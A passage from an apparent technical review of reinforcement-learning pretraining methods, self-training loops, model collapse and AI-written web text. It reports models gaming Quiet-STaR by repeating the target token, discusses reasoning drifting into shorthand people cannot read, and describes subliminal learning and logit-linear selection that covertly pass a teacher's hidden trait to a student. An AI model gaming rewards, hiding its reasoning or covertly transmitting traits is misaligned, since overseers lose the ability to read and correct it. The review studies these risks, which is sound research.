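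If two of the eight responses match, each gets a group-relative advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58 each. Training then makes every token of the two matching responses more likely, including any poor reasoning that happened to end in the right word.

Many tokens are so easy that all eight responses would match, which teaches the policy nothing. Dong and colleagues therefore select the tokens before training. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the text, and they compute the entropy of its predictions at every position:

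entropy = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the 16 most likely next tokens. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 and five give 1.61, while a nearly certain token gives almost 0. They discard the positions below a threshold and train on the rest.

Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which could already reason at length, on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Training ran for 1,000 steps with 256 positions per step, which required about two million responses of up to 8,192 tokens each. They then measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly in 200 held-out samples, classifying positions as easy, medium or hard if their entropy exceeded 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5.

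| Next-token accuracy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

The middle row shows that much of the training must have taught the model how to do the task. The original model could predict over 40% of the easy tokens directly, so its 3.31% is very unlikely to reflect an inability to predict the text. It more likely boxed the wrong thing, such as a whole phrase or a word without its space. With the prompt used in training, at least one of eight responses was right at only 8.5% of positions, so over 90% of groups would have started with no correct response to learn from. A different prompt raised the 8.5% to 19%. The improvement that matters is the 3 to 4 points over direct prediction, and each prediction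 made with reasoning may require thousands of tokens.

Accuracy rose steadily with training compute, and Dong and colleagues fitted a power law to the six data points. The fit is close, but a curve with three free parameters usually fits six points well.

"Reinforcement Pre-Training" compares RPT with plain next-token training on the same corpus, but does not say that the two used equal compute. On 200 questions with checkable answers, the original model scored 51.2%, the RPT model 56.3% and the next-token model 10.7%. After further reinforcement learning on 256 such questions, the scores were 52.7%, 58.3% and 13.0%. The next-token model is a poor baseline because training a reasoning model on short written solutions probably destroyed its tendency to reason, and no developer would use compute that way. The original model is a more informative baseline, and RPT leads it by about ten questions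 out of 200.

RPT raised the original model's score from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the paper's results, the RPT model also scored 14.6 and 1.8 points higher than a model with 32 billion parameters, though the paper claims gains of about 22 and 7 points. The larger model was tested without reasoning.

### A sentence with the same meaning

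*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2025) replaced the next token with the next sentence as the prediction target. Its method, RLPT, comes from Tencent and alternates between two tasks. In autoregressive segment reasoning, the policy predicts the next sentence from the text before it. In middle segment reasoning, it predicts a missing sentence from the text before it and the sentence after it.

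A short proof might have three lines: "Let n be even, so n = 2k. Then n² = 4k². Hence n² is divisible by 4." A policy given only the first line could continue in many reasonable ways, but also providing the last line nearly determines the missing step.

A language model judges whether the prediction matches the text. At first, Li and colleagues required the prediction to have exactly the same meaning as the missing sentence. This was too strict, because some sentences contain a single formula and others half a solution, and the policy often wrote several steps at once. The prediction "Then n² = 4k², which is divisible by 4" would fail if the text put those two steps in separate sentences. Li and colleagues then gave the judge the next several sentences of the text and asked whether the prediction had the same meaning as the beginning of that passage. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise.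 Training became more stable, responses grew longer and mathematics scores improved.

The text came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, online conversations and similar sources. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates, low-quality pages and passages that overlapped with their test sets. For mathematics they added curated questions and answers, so the mathematics results don't come from raw text alone. Before RLPT, they fine-tuned each base model to follow instructions (a "cold start"). Each RLPT step used 512 prompts with eight responses each, which required 4,096 judgments and up to 34 million generated tokens.

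| Qwen3-4B-Base | After cold start | After RLPT |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 31.3 | 39.4 |
| KOR-Bench (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 20.6 | 27.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.9 | 27.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained less, between 0.6 and 3.4 points on six general tests. Llama 3.2 3B gained most on GPQA-Diamond, where its score rose from 16.7% to 28.3%. Guessing gives 25% on that test, so the model may mainly have learned to give its answer in a usable form.

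The main weakness of this evidence is that Li and colleagues never compare RLPT with a model trained under the ordinary next-token loss with the same compute, or even on the same text. They compare it only with the cold-start model and with reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics questions, which brought the cold-start model to 27.6% and 27.7% on the two AIME tests. RLPT alone scored nearly as high, and using both gave 29.9% and 29.0%. Some of that lead may come from compute, because the combined model had more training.

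### A gain in probability

Both methods so far treat a prediction as right or wrong. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, measure how much a thought helps. Their method, from the chip company NVIDIA and several universities, also needs no judge and no selection of tokens. It works as follows:

1. Pick one token at random in a document and have the policy write 16 thoughts about the text before it.
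2. For each thought, compute the probability that the policy gives to the token that really came next, with the prefix and the thought in view.
3. Compute the probability of the same token with no thought, using a slowly updated copy of the policy.
4. Reward the thought with the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

reward = log p(token | prefix, thought) − log p_slow(token | prefix)

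A thought that raises the token's probability from 0.20 to 0.50 gets a reward of log 2.5, or 0.916 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). One that raises it from 0.95 to 0.97 gets only 0.021, so easy tokens have little influence even without a filter. A thought that lowers the probability gets a negative reward.

After every training step, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current policy. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would become too easy to beat, while a copy that kept pace with the policy would shrink the rewards towards zero. They also say the lag prevents the policy from gaming the reward.

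But the next step of their algorithm removes the copy's influence. For a group of G thoughts about the same token, the advantage is

advantage = G/(G − 1) × (reward − mean reward of the group)

The no-thought probability is the same for the whole group, so subtracting the mean cancels it. The table shows four thoughts scored against two baselines.

| Probability with the thought | Reward if the baseline is 0.20 | Reward if it is 0.40 | Advantage in both cases |
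|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 1.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.405 | −0.288 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.21 |
| 0.10 | −0.693 | −1.386 | −1.13 |

The researchers can use the baseline to see whether thinking helps, but it doesn't affect what the policy learns unless their code differs from the published algorithm. They tested four update rates for the copy and got average scores between 38.8% and 39.5%. If the rate can't affect training, those differences show how much the results vary by chance, and other differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

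What does affect training is that the formula lacks GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward remain small.

The compute is modest for pretraining but large for the amount of text. A typical run had 200 steps with 512 documents each, or 170 million tokens of text, and the policy wrote up to 2,048 tokens for each of the 16 thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared this with plain next-token training of the same model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the same dataset of mathematics and general reasoning questions:

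| Training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.19% |
| Next-token, same amount of text | 170 million | 35.01% |
| Next-token, about the same compute | 6 billion | 38.04% |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.36% |

The compute-matched baseline in the third row makes this the strongest evidence for any of the three methods, and RLP beats that baseline by 5.3 points. (An appendix gives the compute-matched score as 35.60%, but that score belongs to a different baseline and makes the lead look larger.) The match in compute is approximate. Hatamizadeh and colleagues count a generated token as using the same compute as a trained one, and argue that this overstates RLP's compute because generation takes about a third of the operations. However, RLP also trains on the thoughts it generates, so those tokens use compute for both generation and training.

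The result is less certain for ordinary text, because the compute-matched comparison used a question dataset. RLP scored 41.7% when trained on academic papers and 41.6% when trained on mathematics textbooks. Both scores are well above the original model's, but there was no compute-matched baseline trained on the same text. RLP scored 42.1% when trained on "web crawl" data, but this data consisted of question–answer pairs taken from web pages.

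Later training also reduces the advantage. On a slightly larger set of tests, RLP led next-token training on the same amount of text by 5.2 points. After both models went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the lead halved to 2.6 points, although the paper describes the gains as compounding.

The same happened on a larger scale with Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. RLP raised its average score from 42.8% to 61.3% with only 250 million tokens of text, but the lead over the model without RLP shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after further training. The original model scored 54.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and ordinary post-training without RLP raised that to 73.6%. So the model already had much of the knowledge, and RLP seems to have drawn it out early. When the researchers sampled several answers to each science question, the final model with RLP scored 64.8%, slightly below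 the 66.9% of the one without.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with RPT. With equal compute, RPT averaged 35.7% and RLP 42.9%. With an equal amount of text, the scores were much closer, at 41.7% and 43.4%, though RPT then had far more rewarded tokens. RLP's developers ran this comparison, and they used a small base model, whereas the original RPT work started from a large reasoning model. A small base model probably produces few exact matches at first, so the comparison favours RLP.

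The three methods compare as follows:

| | RPT | RLPT | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 for an exact match | 1 for a match in meaning | Gain in log-probability |
| Models | 14B reasoning model | Base models, 3B to 8B | Base models, 1.7B to 14B |
| Text | Competition mathematics | Filtered web text, curated mathematics questions | Papers, textbooks, web questions, reasoning datasets |
| Comparison with next-token training | Same corpus, no stated match in compute | None | Matched for compute on one dataset |

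### Turning the scores into preference pairs

All three groups use their scores directly for reinforcement learning, but the same scores can also produce preference pairs. The prefix becomes the prompt, a high-scoring thought becomes the chosen response, and a low-scoring thought becomes the rejected response. A developer could then use these pairs to train the policy with DPO or a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss.

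With exact matching, two successes and six failures give 12 possible pairs, all from one prefix, so it would be sensible to keep only one or two. With log-probabilities, the no-thought baseline cancels again, and the gap between the first and last thoughts in the table above is log(0.50/0.10), or 1.61. A minimum gap of, say, 0.5 would exclude pairs from easy tokens, where the probability may be 0.97 with the best thought and 0.95 with the worst.

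A single token is weak evidence about a whole chain of thought, because a bad thought can predict it by chance. Scoring each thought on the next 20 or 50 tokens would make this less likely. In the train example, a thought with the right speed should also help to predict the arrival time two sentences later. The pairs also need the usual precautions for synthetic pairs, such as matching the thoughts by length. Xiao and colleagues found that the best and worst of many samples made poor DPO pairs, and this may apply here too.

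A reward model trained on such pairs would take only the prefix and the thought as input. Unlike the original scores, it could therefore be used to rank reasoning about a user's question, for which no true continuation exists. It is an open question whether the model would learn to recognise sound reasoning or just the style of thoughts that precede easy text.

### The next-token loss as a reward

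Ordinary pretraining can itself be written as reinforcement learning with no thoughts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, treat each token as a complete one-step task. The policy π samples a token a, receives a reward r(a), and stops. The direction that increases the expected reward is

Σₐ π(a) r(a) ∇ log π(a)

where ∇ denotes the gradient, the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. For the next-token loss, the direction is simply ∇ log π(x), where x is the true token. The two are equal if

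r(x) = 1/π(x), and r(a) = 0 for every other token

If the true token has probability 0.25, the policy would sample it a quarter of the time and receive a reward of 4 each time, for an average push of 1 toward that token. If the probability is 0.01, the policy would sample it one time in a hundred and receive a reward of 100, so the average push would still be 1. Wrong tokens need no penalty because probabilities sum to 1, so raising the true token's probability lowers the total for the others.

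An exact-match reward is 1 in both cases, so the average update is 0.25 for the first token and 0.01 for the second. GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets only part of this difference. Without thoughts, RPT would therefore be a slower form of pretraining that learns little from tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so the case for these methods depends on what the thoughts add.

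For RLP, the addition can be stated exactly. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that a thought's expected reward equals the next-token loss without the thought minus the loss with it, averaged over the tokens that could follow the prefix. A thought can't reduce the loss below a certain floor, though. Suppose p* is the true distribution of the next token. The expected loss of any prediction q is the entropy of p* plus the divergence of q from p*, which is never negative. It follows that

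expected reward ≤ divergence of the no-thought prediction from p*

The policy generates the thought from the prefix alone, so the thought contains no new information about the text that follows. It can only correct errors in the model's immediate prediction. For example, if the model already assigns a probability of one half to a fair coin landing heads, reasoning about the next toss will not improve its prediction.

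### When thinking first should help

These methods should help most with tokens that the prefix determines but that a model cannot work out in one step, such as the average speed in the train example. The policy must also sometimes produce a useful thought, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) isolates both conditions in a small experiment. A model receives a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give their product. Some training examples show only the answer. Others first show the running products, which for the list −1, 1, −1, −1 are −1, −1, 1, −1. Each running product takes one easy multiplication, whereas learning to give the product of 50 numbers directly is extremely hard.

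When a quarter of the examples were long, a model trained on next-token prediction learned to write correct long answers a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time. When it always chose its most likely output, it gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after training on about ten million examples. Reinforcement learning on correct answers then brought it to 100% accuracy almost immediately.

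Simple arithmetic explains why long answers take over so quickly. Out of 100 sampled answers, 25 are long and all correct, while 75 are short and about half of those are correct by luck. If training keeps only the correct answers, long ones make up 25 of the remaining 62.5, or 40%. Another round raises their share to 57%. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the model prefers long answers once their share exceeds about a third, so one round is enough in this idealised calculation. Starting reinforcement learning too early could fail because the model had not yet learned to calculate the running products.

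Their reward is for correct answers rather than for matching web text, so the result applies to RPT, RLPT and RLP only by analogy, though it fits some of those methods' results. Nemotron's pretraining data included text from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which would give RLP plenty of worked reasoning to amplify. On a Nemotron checkpoint that had seen only a fifth of its pretraining data, RLP raised the mathematics average from 21.9% to 50.1% and the accuracy of sampled science answers from 5.7% to 12.0%. Worked steps are more common in mathematics, which may explain the difference.

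The length limit on thoughts also affects the results. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited thoughts to 64 tokens, the trained model averaged 11.5%, far below its 34.0% before training. The average rose to 38.9% at 1,024 tokens and 42.2% at 2,048, with almost no further gain at 4,096. The sharp fall with short thoughts suggests that the training changes how the model answers questions in general. If so, the gains with long thoughts may partly come from a habit of writing out more steps, which a developer could also teach in other ways.

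Wu and colleagues varied the starting policy by training models of up to 20 billion parameters from scratch with altered rewards for the true token. When a model gives that token a probability of 0.20, the standard reward is 5. One version raised it to about 5.5, which concentrates the model's predictions, and another lowered it to about 4.2, which spreads them out. In later reinforcement learning on mathematics, the more concentrated models did better, even though one might expect more varied outputs to help a model discover more. Sampling many implausible tokens apparently does little to produce useful thoughts. The more varied models also quickly lost their variety and began to write shorter answers.

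### Random tokens, paraphrases and mistaken authors

Many tokens are unpredictable no matter how much the policy reasons. High entropy may mean that predicting a token takes careful calculation, or that the author could have written any of five names. RPT's filter removes trivial tokens but cannot separate these two cases. Suppose the next token is the weekday on which a meeting took place, and all five days are equally likely. If the policy guesses at random, there is an 83% chance that some of its eight guesses are right and others wrong. GRPO will then reinforce the lucky guesses, which adds the same kind of noise as guessing at masked questions does.

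The log-probability reward handles this case better because it penalises unjustified confidence. If a thought gives Tuesday a probability of 0.90 and each other day 0.025, it earns 1.50 when Tuesday is right and −2.08 when it is not. Since Tuesday is right one time in five, the average is −1.36. A thought that leaves all five days at 0.20 earns 0, which is the best possible average. The exact-match reward gives both thoughts the same average score.

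In RLP, the policy also writes its thought before it sees the answer, so it can name the target token only by guessing it. This matters because, according to Dong and colleagues, models could game an earlier method, Quiet-STaR (2024), by repeating the target token in the reasoning.

Paraphrase is a problem for both token-based rewards. After "Electric force grows with charge", a thought that makes "magnitude" more likely will usually make "size" less likely, so RLP may penalise correct physics as RPT does. RLPT accepts paraphrases but depends on a judge, and its prefix rule encourages vague predictions. "We now combine these results" is a safer guess than the resulting formula, and both earn a reward of 1. Li and colleagues observed longer responses, but this doesn't show whether the predictions became more or less vague, because the length includes the reasoning.

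The most serious objection is that all three methods reward agreement with the author. The web page described earlier gets the area of a room wrong and so prices the carpet at $162 instead of $168. Under RLP, a thought that repeats the mistake and raises the probability of the printed price from 0.60 to 0.90 earns 0.41, while a thought that corrects the area and lowers that probability from 0.60 to 0.10 earns −1.79. Exact matching and a faithful judge would also give the mistaken thought the higher reward.

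Hatamizadeh and colleagues reply that the reward depends on real text, so a policy can't raise it merely by becoming more confident, and that scores improved on tests with checkable answers. The first point is correct, but it doesn't address the problem that real text can be wrong. The second is good evidence that predicting mostly correct text and reasoning correctly go together in mathematics and science, but weak evidence about subjects where authors often repeat misconceptions or have something to sell. The benchmarks in all three papers cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and puzzles, so they don't show whether these rewards make a model more honest or more careful with dangerous requests.

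### Whether the reasoning stays readable

None of the three rewards requires the reasoning to make sense to a person. In RLP, the same network writes the thought and uses it, so shorthand that people can't read would earn as much reward as a clear explanation if it made the actual text equally probable. RPT and RLPT require a readable prediction at the end but do not score the reasoning before it. Their main training runs also had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and such a penalty tends to keep the language ordinary.

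Hatamizadeh and colleagues made the most direct check by reading 50 randomly chosen thoughts, which they found grammatical and relevant to the text. They give no scores and no comparison with thoughts from before training, so this was more of an informal inspection. Their printed example follows a news item about a school ornament competition that breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The thought is that the next sentence will probably add a detail, such as what the winners receive, and that the neutral news tone should continue. This is readable, but it is hard to see how it would help much in choosing the next word.

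Dong and colleagues counted keywords in 200 responses and found that the RPT model used words such as "probably", which they take as signs of forming a hypothesis, 161.8% more often than the original model did when solving problems. This measures vocabulary, and guessing the next word naturally encourages words like "probably". Some of the RPT model's printed reasoning is about layout rather than mathematics, such as whether a space or a line of formatting comes next. In one clear example from Li and colleagues, the policy works through a Fourier transform and predicts the sentence that states the result.

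A better test would give the thoughts to a different model, or to people, and measure whether the thoughts help them predict the text too. If a thought helps only the policy that wrote it, its value probably does not come from its apparent meaning. In the meantime, a penalty for drifting from the starting model would be a worthwhile precaution. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues added one, the average score fell by only 0.7 to 0.8 points, about as much as the baseline's average varied across their update rates, though training needed more memory and each step took longer.

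## What happens when each model trains the next

Developers can run most of these methods repeatedly, with each model supplying training data for the next. A habit that is barely noticeable in one round can then grow into a strong tendency, and rare kinds of text can disappear.

Suppose a chat model ends slightly too many answers with a reassuring sentence, and the model that judges its answers rates those with such endings slightly higher. This pattern can spread through three feedback loops.

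In the self-training loop, the developer samples several answers per prompt from the policy, has a judge pick the best, trains the policy on the picks and samples again. Reassuring endings are more common among the picks than among the samples, and the next round of samples starts from that higher rate. Reinforcement learning with GRPO repeats this loop at every training step.

In the successor loop, a finished model helps train a newer one. The finished model scores continuations of corpus text or rewrites documents, and the new model trains on the results and later becomes the judge. The new model can learn the reassuring endings from the rewrites and the preference for them from the scores.

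In the web loop, people post model-written answers on blogs, online shops and forums, crawlers collect the pages, and developers put them into the next training corpus. This can happen without anyone intending it. The loop also selects outputs, because people post the ones they like, but one turn can take months or years.

### How a small preference grows

An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. A model starts out writing two kinds of text, A and B, equally often. In each round, the current model writes many pairs of texts, a judge picks one from each pair, and the next model learns to write A and B in the same proportions as the picks. When a pair contains one of each, the judge picks A 60% of the time.

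If a is the current share of A, both texts are A with probability a², and the pair is mixed with probability 2a(1 − a). The share in the next round is

a′ = a² + 0.6 × 2a(1 − a) = 1.2a − 0.2a²

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 69% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

The judge's preference for A stays at 60 to 40, but A's share passes 73% after five rounds and keeps growing toward 100%. Growth slows as B becomes rare because fewer pairs contain both.

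Now suppose that half of each round's training data is fresh text from outside the loop, in which A and B are equally common. The formula becomes

a′ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.2a − 0.2a²) = 0.25 + 0.6a − 0.1a²

and the share of A settles near 55%. Smaller amounts of fresh text also prevent a takeover, but they leave a larger imbalance:

| Fresh text in each round | Share of A in the long run |
|---|---|
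| None | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 55% |

Fresh text pulls the share back towards 50% in every round, but it doesn't correct the judge. The share settles where this pull balances the judge's preference.

### What repeated selection maximises

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that a person or program chooses one of K outputs with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward the chooser implicitly assigns to an output. The invented example is the case K = 2, with exp(r) 1.5 times as high for A as for B. If each new model trains only on the chosen outputs, the average of exp(r) rises every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain.

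When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by exp(r) and normalises. After t rounds the total factor is exp(tr), which gives the same solution that RLHF would reach with a drift penalty of β = 1/t. Five rounds correspond to β = 0.2, and each further round weakens the penalty. In the invented example, A would reach 88% after five rounds instead of 74%.

Ordinary next-token training on outputs that someone chose because they liked them is a form of preference training, even without a reward model or rejected responses. It optimises the model for that person's preferences, including any they would not defend.

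Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on ten kinds of picture, and in each round they kept 2,500 of the 50,000 images it generated. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in *any* of the ten kinds. This reward doesn't explicitly favour any kind, but the proportions of the ten kinds still became more and more uneven, presumably because some are easier for the classifier to recognise. When the kept images made up only a third of the training data and real images the rest, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

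Their guarantee that a mixed loop stays close to the real data applies only when the chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates. That limit is one half with two candidates and one eighth with eight. The invented example uses two candidates and lies just outside the guarantee, but it still settles. The proofs also assume a model that can learn any distribution exactly.

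A fixed judge is a milder case than one that changes with the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that people's preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. An output with a large enough early advantage then stays dominant, so which output wins depends on the starting point. The paper is about human users, but a judge built from the latest model could drift in a similar way. Suppose the judge in the invented example prefers A at a rate always ten points above A's current share, such as 60% when the share is 50%. A then reaches 97% after five rounds. If half the training text is fresh, A settles near 59%.

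Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data (text or images from a fixed outside source) leads to a single stable outcome from any starting point. They do not show that a small amount is enough. At a moderate sharpness of choice, one of their general bounds guarantees stability only if synthetic data is below about 1% of the total. Real loops may well be stable with much more synthetic data, as the invented example is, but developers can't use the theory to work out how much is safe.

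### Losing rare text without a judge

Model-written data can also cause problems when nobody selects it. Shumailov and colleagues found that models degrade when each generation trains on text from the one before. They introduced the term "model collapse" for this in 2023 and published their work in *Nature* in 2024. One cause is sampling. A fact that appears in one document in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 documents, and a model trained without that fact cannot pass it on.

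Much of the later debate is about what happens to the original data. In the early experiments, each generation's text replaced the previous training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. Test error then levelled off at a fairly low value instead of growing.

Estimating an average shows why. Suppose the first generation estimates it from n real measurements, and every later generation produces n artificial measurements scattered around its predecessor's estimate. If the artificial data replaces the old data, each generation adds as much variance to the estimate as the first one had, so after ten generations the variance is ten times as large. If the data accumulates, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the total. Its random error moves the estimate a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much variance. Relative to the first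 estimate, the variance approaches

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

This limit gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this. It concludes that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero, and that larger models generally suffer more when synthetic text differs a lot from real text. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. In the example, accumulation stops the error from growing without limit, but the variance stays 64% higher than it was with real data alone. Accumulation therefore prevents collapse if the word means runaway error, but not if it means doing worse than training on real data. Accumulation also requires the tenth generation to train on ten times as much data as the first.

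### Why self-training studies disagree

Some researchers report that language models improve when trained on their own text, while others report that the models get worse. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* that the two groups run different experiments. Studies that find improvement tend to use strong models with carefully designed prompts and filters, and to measure task performance. Studies that find collapse tend to use small models that generate text with little guidance, and to measure how well those models still predict the original corpus.

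To separate these factors, Nakamura and colleagues combined strong models with the simple procedure. They used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose pretraining corpus is public. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then continued pretraining on them. It started each text either without a prompt or with the first 3 or 64 tokens of a corpus passage. The table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

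| Text used in training | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| Three rounds, starting from nothing | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Three rounds, starting from 3 tokens | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Three rounds, starting from 64 tokens | 59.0 | 63.6 |

Every average fell, though by no more than 2.2 points. The models also got worse at predicting the original corpus over the three rounds. Filtering the text by predictability did not raise the 7B average above its starting point.

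Some of the loss comes from the extra training itself. The 13B model averaged 64.5 after one round on its own text and 65.1 after training on a billion tokens from the original corpus, so the 0.6-point difference is a better estimate of the damage from one round than the full drop. GPT-4o also compared the 7B model's text with the original corpus. When the model wrote without a prompt, GPT-4o preferred the corpus 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third.

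Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-training depends on outside intelligence that people build into the procedure. Their results support the claim that a strong model alone doesn't prevent decline. However, they did not run a carefully designed procedure, so their explanation for other groups' successes remains an inference. The inference is plausible because a filter that runs unit tests on generated programs, for example, adds information that the model did not have.

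Information can also come from parts of the corpus that ordinary training uses poorly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, a method first released in 2025, exploit the relations between documents, such as those between a research paper and the code that implements it. They proceed as follows:

1. Find pairs of similar documents in the corpus.
2. Train a model that has already been pretrained on the corpus to write the second document of a pair from the first.
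3. Give this model documents from the corpus and have it write a new one for each.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the real and synthetic documents together.

For instance, the model used a real guide to San Diego coffee houses to write one piece about espresso machines and another comparing the city's coffee with New York's.

Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same total number of tokens. The baseline repeated the limited real text about 20 times, and an "oracle" had access to far more real text. The table gives average accuracy on question answering.

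| Model size and training tokens | Repeated real text | Real and synthetic text | Much more real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 200 billion | 47.66% | 49.98% | 53.20% |
| 3B, 1 trillion | 55.35% | 56.19% | 57.08% |
| 6B, 1 trillion | 58.29% | 59.61% | 60.55% |

The synthetic text produced between 42% and 58% of the oracle's gain. The paper describes the oracle as having 20 times as much unique text, but in the larger runs it had less than ten times as much (482 billion tokens against 50 billion).

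Several differences from Nakamura and colleagues' set-up can explain the better result. Real text made up between 62.5 and 87.5% of the training tokens, and the model that wrote the synthetic text had learned from pairs of documents. The baseline was also easier to beat, since synthetic text only had to be more useful than a twentieth pass over the same pages. The method also relied on a separate embedding model to find the similar documents, so it was not entirely self-contained.

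Yang and colleagues ran the procedure only once. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smallest run and 6.5% in the largest, compared with 1.8% of real documents. If a second model were trained on these synthetic documents and then generated its own, the errors might accumulate.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a habit can spread even when a reader could not find it in the data, as they could in principle in the cases so far. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains something other than numbers. They then fine-tune a "student"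 from the same base model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

Trait transfer depends strongly on how the student trains. Feng and colleagues used 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a strong preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all its parameters, and 87% of the time when it trained through a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that allows only very simple changes to the model. Penalizing large changes and using more lists also strengthened the transfer. For each set-up, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

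Transfer also depends on whether the teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues held that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model. Later work found that it is strongest with one, though Feng and colleagues observed weak transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also lists the fine-tuning set-up and the task as conditions, and again found stronger transfer with more teacher-written data.

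For preference training, the most worrying version involves no model-written text. In logit-linear selection, a teacher π with a hidden instruction s selects pairs from an existing preference dataset. It gives each pair the weight

w = [log π(chosen | x, s) − log π(rejected | x, s)] − [log π(chosen | x) − log π(rejected | x)]

where x is the prompt. If the teacher favours the chosen response by 2.0 without the instruction and by 2.3 with it, w is 0.3. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest weights and train a student on them with DPO. Every label stays as it was, and every response may come from a person, but the selection carries the bias.

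Feng and colleagues obtained such transfer with 15,000 pairs from SHP, the Reddit dataset. The transfer grew stronger with a larger β and vanished when β was small. So a penalty for drifting from the starting model, though a sensible precaution against unreadable reasoning, does not protect against this transfer.

These experiments show that a judge can pass on a trait by choosing among other people's texts, but not how much an ordinary judge passes on, because the teacher had a deliberate bias and selected pairs for that bias alone. A judge that selects for quality would presumably send a much weaker signal, but it might do so over millions of pairs.

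### How much of the web models have written

The web loop depends on how much model-written text reaches the next corpus. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages by the month the Internet Archive first saved them. By mid-2025, a detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

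A crawl also collects old pages, so the share of the whole web is lower. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and corrected for detector errors. They estimate that 24% of pages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. Among English-only pages, the share was 33%.

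In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a detector that flagged only 10% of English pages, collected a month earlier from the same archive, as having significant signs of AI authorship. They did not correct for the detector's errors. The threefold gap between these two careful studies suggests that any single figure is a rough guide.

Model-written web pages differ from other web pages in ways that a reward model could learn. Dolezal and colleagues found them 33% more similar to each other in meaning and about twice as positive in tone. The researchers found no significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate or more uniform in style.

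Some researchers expect training on earlier models' output to affect mainly pretraining, since post-training mostly uses newly generated data. But post-training is also affected when its preference data is made from web text. If a model wrote the page, treating the page's actual continuation as the preferred answer rewards the new model for agreeing with the one that wrote it.

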